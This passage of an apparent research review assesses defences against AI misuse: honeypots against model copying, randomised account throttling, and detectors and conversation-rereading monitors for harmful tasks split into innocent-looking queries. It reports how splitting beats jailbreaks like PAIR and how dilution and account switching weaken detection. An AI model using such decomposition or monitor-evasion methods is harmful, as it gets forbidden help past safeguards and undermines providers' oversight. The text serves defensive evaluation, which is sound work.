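The researchers had a language model propose such topics and kept only those that barely improved a test model's results on the relevant exams. For each field, they arranged 1,500 topics in a network where each topic leads to three others and none leads back to useful material. When a session's suspicion score passes the threshold, the system adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to each answer. An attacker who chooses new queries from terms in earlier answers may ask about that topic, and the next answer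 then leads to another topic in the network.

In the experiments, an attacker trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 100 and 2,000 answers from GPT-4.1 about medicine, finance or law. The honeypot reduced the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 by 6.2% on average. A copy that would otherwise agree on 70% of questions would still agree on about 64% if the figure means percentage points, or about 66% if it means a proportion. The honeypot therefore makes copying slightly less rewarding but hardly prevents it.

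The paper also claims a guaranteed minimum for the average share of queries that the attacker wastes. If the attacker has F topics left to explore when the trap starts, each answer adds k useless ones, and n queries remain, the claimed minimum is

1 − (1 − k/(F + k))^n

The claim is false as stated. Its main assumption allows an attacker who is equally uncertain about every topic and so picks one at random. If 100 topics and 100 queries remain, and each answer adds one useless topic, the formula implies that at least 63% of these queries are wasted, but the actual average is 37%. The formula here gives the chance that the last query is wasted, which is much higher than the average because useless topics accumulate.

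The trap is also hard to time, because the suspicion score rises with the share of the attacker's total queries already sent, and a provider doesn't know that total. With the published settings, the trap starts after about a seventh of the total at the earliest, or 286 queries for an attacker who will send 2,000. A provider that overestimates the total will start the trap too late, while underestimating it will trigger the trap for honest users with long sessions.

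Honest users lost no accuracy, according to the paper, and an irrelevant remark at the end of an answer does little harm. But the measurements used exam questions in place of honest users' queries, and real patients or investors may ask very different questions. The honeypot also works only on attackers who choose their queries based on earlier answers. It would do little against Khilar's plain campaign, which sends problems from an existing dataset, or against a relay, whose customers decide what to ask. The score covers one session at a time, so dividing a campaign into several sessions also delays the trap.

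### Slowing accounts at random

Khilar used simulations to test randomised throttling. Each week, the provider randomly chooses whether to slow a group of suspected accounts, and it measures whether a second group sends more queries on the relevant topic when it slows the first.

Over twelve weeks there are 4,094 possible schedules with at least one slow week and one normal one. The provider calculates the difference between slow and normal weeks under the schedule it used, then repeats the calculation on the same data for every other schedule. If only 1% of schedules give a difference at least as large, the result has a 1% chance of arising among unrelated accounts. Because the provider chose the schedule at random, the test doesn't need the clean historical data that Khilar's monitor depends on, at least once the provider has found a suspect group.

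On WildChat data, the test raised one false alarm in 120 attack-free runs. It detected the campaign every time when the suspect group held about half of the attacker's accounts and the attacker's remaining accounts took over that group's work. Alibaba reportedly moved its traffic to other accounts after a ban, which is the kind of reaction the test is designed to detect.

A campaign that didn't move its work escaped detection but lost 40% of its queries. At 1,640 queries a week, it would still collect about 11,800 in twelve weeks, more than the 10,000 that gave Khilar's student 15.9 points. The test is therefore too slow to prevent copying on this scale, though it might help a provider confirm a suspicion before banning a large group of accounts.

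The test flags many honest accounts. In populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, the provider would slow about 16 to 42 honest accounts for each campaign it detected. An honest team of 20 that shares its work also triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs.

Khilar also simulated a milder test that doesn't slow anyone down. Each answer ends with one of four equally useful suggestions for a next question, chosen at random, and the provider checks whether a suggestion shown to one account turns up as a query from another. If the attacker drew a tenth of its queries from these suggestions, the test detected the campaign within four weeks 62% of the time. It never detected a campaign that used a fixed list of queries, and it was exactly as likely to flag an honest team that shares answers as it was to flag an attacker.

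## What has been measured when a harmful task is split into harmless-looking queries?

When an attacker wants forbidden help rather than hidden text, the relevant measure is uplift, the difference between what the attacker achieves with the model and what the same attacker could achieve without it, using a web search or a weaker model. Much of what a harmful task requires may already be public, and a model that repeats a textbook provides little uplift even if its answer sounds alarming.

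Researchers measure uplift by using a weaker model as the attacker. This model splits a harmful task into queries that look harmless, sends them to a stronger model with safety training, and combines the answers.

### What an attacker learns from innocent questions

Glukhov and colleagues, who proposed information censorship, also tested how much such queries reveal. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each question they compared the probability that the attacking model gave to the correct answer before the attack, p, with the probability afterwards, p′:

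gain = p′ × log(p′/p)

Using natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores 0.02 and one from 10% to 90% scores 1.98. The two would score the same without the first factor.

The 2024 version of the paper used questions that the safety filter Llama Guard 3 flags when someone asks them directly. The same filter checked every query and answer during the attacks. The researchers compared splitting with PAIR, a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of refusing) that rewords the forbidden question itself. A typical attack took six queries.

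| Attacking model and method | Gain, biology | Gain, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, splitting | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, splitting | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Splitting gained more and raised fewer flags in all four comparisons, although the difference in gain for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance. An average of 0.34 flags means that at least 66% of those attacks raised none. The table reports both gain and flags, but not the filter's false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest questions it would flag.

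The score is flawed because the factor p′ removes almost all of the penalty for becoming confidently wrong. An attacker that starts undecided between four options and then becomes certain of one at random is still right a quarter of the time, but its average gain is 0.35. Several of the gains in the table are no higher than that. The comparison between the two methods is more trustworthy than the individual numbers, though one method might score higher only because it makes the attacker more confident.

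The version Glukhov and colleagues published in 2025 is larger, with 744 questions, three attacking models and four targets, including versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. It adds a second measure, the share of initially wrong answers that the attack corrected. This measure doesn't count right answers that became wrong, and an attacker who guessed again at random would score 25%. Splitting beat PAIR here too, and it did about as well against a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Either the forgetting was incomplete or part of the measured gain doesn't come from the target's knowledge.

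All of these models date from 2024, and later work casts doubt on the questions as well. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. Splitting questions that a model would answer directly only made the results worse. Glukhov and colleagues had chosen questions that their filters would block, so their attacker had a reason to split them. Without those filters, though, a leading model of the time would probably have answered most of them.

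### Tasks that require a stronger model

Brown and colleagues built their benchmark, BSD, around three requirements. Weak models must fail at the tasks, because otherwise the attacker doesn't need a strong one. Strong models with safety training must refuse them, because otherwise the attacker can just ask. Strong models without safety restrictions must be able to answer them, because a task that no model can solve would make every defence look perfect. Older test sets fail the first requirement. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak.

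GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of candidate questions, of which 50 in biology and 15 in cybersecurity passed all the filters. A question counted as answerable if DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all gave the same answer. No expert set the answer key, so a misconception shared by all three models would count as correct. The ranking of ten models on BSD closely matched their ranking on other biology tests (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions), which is some evidence that the questions measure real ability.

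Uplift on a set of tasks T is then

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r is the share of tasks solved, with the strong model's help in the first term and by the weak model alone in the second. The formula doesn't subtract what a web search would have provided, so information that the attacker could have looked up still counts as uplift.

The weak model in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, which scored close to random guessing on its own. Each attack could send up to twelve queries per task. The table shows the share of biology questions solved. The third column gives the best result among four jailbreaks, and the last column gives the result for an improved version of splitting.

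| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Splitting made the most difference with GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. On most of the other models, splitting did about as well as the best jailbreak or slightly worse. The paper gives margins of error of about 2 points, but with 50 questions, the choice of questions could add as many as 7 points. Splitting's lead on GPT-5 exceeds that uncertainty, but most of the other differences do not.

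Only part of the improvement over guessing comes from the strong model. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and answered the pieces itself, it solved 28% to 33%, so GPT-5's answers added about 20 percentage points. The gain over guessing is also modest in bits. Picking the right answer from four options takes 2 bits, and being right 51% of the time corresponds to about 0.2 bits if the errors are spread evenly. This figure counts only the information in the attacker's final choice, so someone who read GPT-5's answers might learn more.

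Uplift shrinks when the attacker starts with a better model. Qwen3-235B solved 73% of the questions with or without GPT-5's help, although it gained 12 points with help from Gemini 2.5. (A Qwen3 model helped set the answer key, which may raise Qwen3-235B's score.) Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but mainly because it refused many of the questions when asked directly, and an attacker could remove those refusals by retraining it. Uplift therefore depends on both models and has to be measured again whenever either model improves.

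### Detecting queries and detecting users

Models still refused many of the supposedly harmless-looking queries in these experiments. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the partial queries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, so an attacker who sent twelve would get about six or seven refusals. A provider could notice this pattern by counting refusals per account, but the detectors in the paper score the text of the queries instead.

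Brown and colleagues report detection as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful query a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.60 on queries from split tasks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of each attack, it reached 0.76 on split tasks and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

The harmless queries in this test came from splitting WMDP questions in the same way, so the detector had to distinguish one set of specialised questions from another. Most users of a chat service never ask such questions and would be easier to clear, but the test is realistic for an honest biologist.

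Weak signals from individual queries can add up to a strong one if the detector combines scores across an account. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 means that harmful queries score one standard deviation higher on average than harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector would catch a single harmful query 9% of the time. If it added up the scores of twelve independent harmful queries from the same account, it would catch the account 87% of the time. But if those twelve were scattered among 388 ordinary queries and the detector added up all 400 scores, it would catch the account only about 4% of the time, because random variation in the ordinary scores would hide the difference.

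To limit this effect, Brown and colleagues keep only the 30 most suspicious queries in each user's history and ask a model to judge them together. AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. On the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.86 corresponds to a detection rate of about 21% at a 1% false-alarm rate, or 60% at 10%.

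The next table shows how often a flag was correct when the researchers set each detector to catch 90% of its targets. The first detector flags queries and the second flags users, so the trend within each column matters more than the comparison between columns.

| Harmful share of an attacker's queries | Correct flags, single queries | Correct flags, users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 19% |
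| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 1 in 4,000 | below 0.1% | 17% |

Keeping the most suspicious queries makes the detector far less sensitive to dilution, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong. That share is not a false-positive rate in the usual sense, although the paper lists it as one. The usual rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the tested users were attackers.

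The user-level detector works only if the provider can tell which queries come from the same person. Brown and colleagues discuss attackers who change accounts but don't test them. They argue that new accounts take money and effort, that switching may itself look unusual, and that providers could check identities more strictly, as banks do. They also point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped partly by banning accounts, though they note that Anthropic didn't say how the attackers had divided their activity. These arguments are reasonable, but twelve queries are few enough to send from twelve separate accounts, which would leave the provider judging each query on its own.

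### Monitors that reread the conversation

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed sequential monitors, which reread the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives, and built a test set for them called DecomposedHarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes it as a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents that a model split into innocent-looking requests and people then checked. According to that paper's summary, Chen and colleagues found that sequential monitors worked well even on cheap models, but that unrelated harmless requests made attacks harder to recognise.

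For their own benchmark, Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful sequences of 3 to 13 requests each, and 583 harmless sequences, from DecomposedHarm. A language model, Gemma 4, turned them into full conversations in which an agent carries out each request with simulated tools. Another part of the benchmark covers malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages. The table shows detection rates at a false-alarm rate of at most 10% per conversation.

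| Model running the monitor | Sees only the agent's latest message | Rereads everything | Rereads everything, judges the latest action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 97% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81% | 98% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 93% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 69% | 88% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 55% | 55% |

Every model tested with both kinds of monitor did better with memory. Claude Haiku's rates are low partly because it scored conversations in whole numbers from 1 to 10. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless conversations, which is over the limit. A threshold of 10 caught 55% of attacks and flagged none of roughly 130 harmless conversations, a better result than the table suggests.

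Few large providers could review 10% of all conversations, particularly when attacks are rare. When the limit was set at flagging 2% of harmless conversations, five of the six main set-ups with Gemma, counting both parts of the benchmark, had no usable threshold, because more than 2% of harmless conversations received the highest possible score.

Pramod and colleagues also ask when the first flag appears. They give a monitor credit only if the flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completes the goal. By this standard, the best monitor on Gemma got credit in only 50% of attacks, because most of the other flags came too early. An early flag on a real attack still helps limit what the attacker gains. Of 21 early flags they examined, 18 were on preparation for the harmful step, such as gathering information. Late flags came in no more than 3% of attacks.

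Adding unrelated requests here lowered detection rates by only 1 to 5 points on the two models tested. But the dilution was mild, with an even chance of one extra request in each gap, or about three in a typical sequence of seven. The monitors also reread everything, so they didn't lose track of earlier requests. The result is compatible with the much larger effect in BSD, where harmful queries could be as rare as one in 4,000.

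Rereading takes a lot of compute, however. For a conversation of 40 messages with 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 4,000 tokens, while one that rereads the conversation after every message processes 82,000. Doubling the conversation's length doubles the first number and roughly quadruples the second, so an attacker who adds ordinary requests also raises the provider's costs. Asking the monitor to reason step by step makes it write ten to a hundred times as much text. A cheaper model can offset some of this, and a fixed store of 30 queries, as in BSD, limits the compute needed for each check.

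The detection rates in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark are much higher than the 60% at a 10% false-alarm rate implied by BSD's best user-level result, but the tasks are very different. Each attack in the newer benchmark takes place in one conversation and ends with an agent visibly doing something harmful, whereas the attacker in BSD only asks questions, and the honest users ask similar ones. The newer benchmark's attacks are also fixed recordings that don't react to the monitor, and one model wrote all of the agent's messages and tool results. Pramod and colleagues say that good results don't show robustness against a deliberate adversary.

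### Does any study vary the size of the steps?

None of these papers measures how the attacker's gain trades off against detection as the queries get smaller. Glukhov and colleagues compare two kinds of attack, which gives only two data points for each attacking model. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, every harmful conversation reaches its goal, so the gain never varies. The attacks differ in length, but each length belongs to a different task, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of the task.

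Brown and colleagues come closest to measuring how the number of pieces affects detection. Their attacker solved more questions when they increased the number of queries per task. In a separate analysis of how a small model represents the queries internally, they found that splitting a task more finely made the pieces more similar to harmless questions. Both results favour the attacker, but neither includes a detection rate for each number of pieces.

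An attacker who uses four times as many queries is equally visible to a detector that adds up scores if the average gap between the attacker's scores and those of honest queries halves. Smaller steps are safer for the attacker if the gap shrinks by more than that, and riskier if it shrinks by less. If the detector judges each query alone, the chance of flagging each one has to fall to about a quarter to keep the overall risk the same. Queries that look more harmless than before may still not meet either condition.

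Researchers could make most of the missing measurement with the existing benchmark. They could split the same 50 tasks into 3, 6, 12 and 24 queries, run the same detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate, and record how many tasks the attacker solved before the first flag in each case. They would need to compare the attacker with honest users who have equally long histories, because a detector that keeps the most suspicious queries will find more of them in a longer record.
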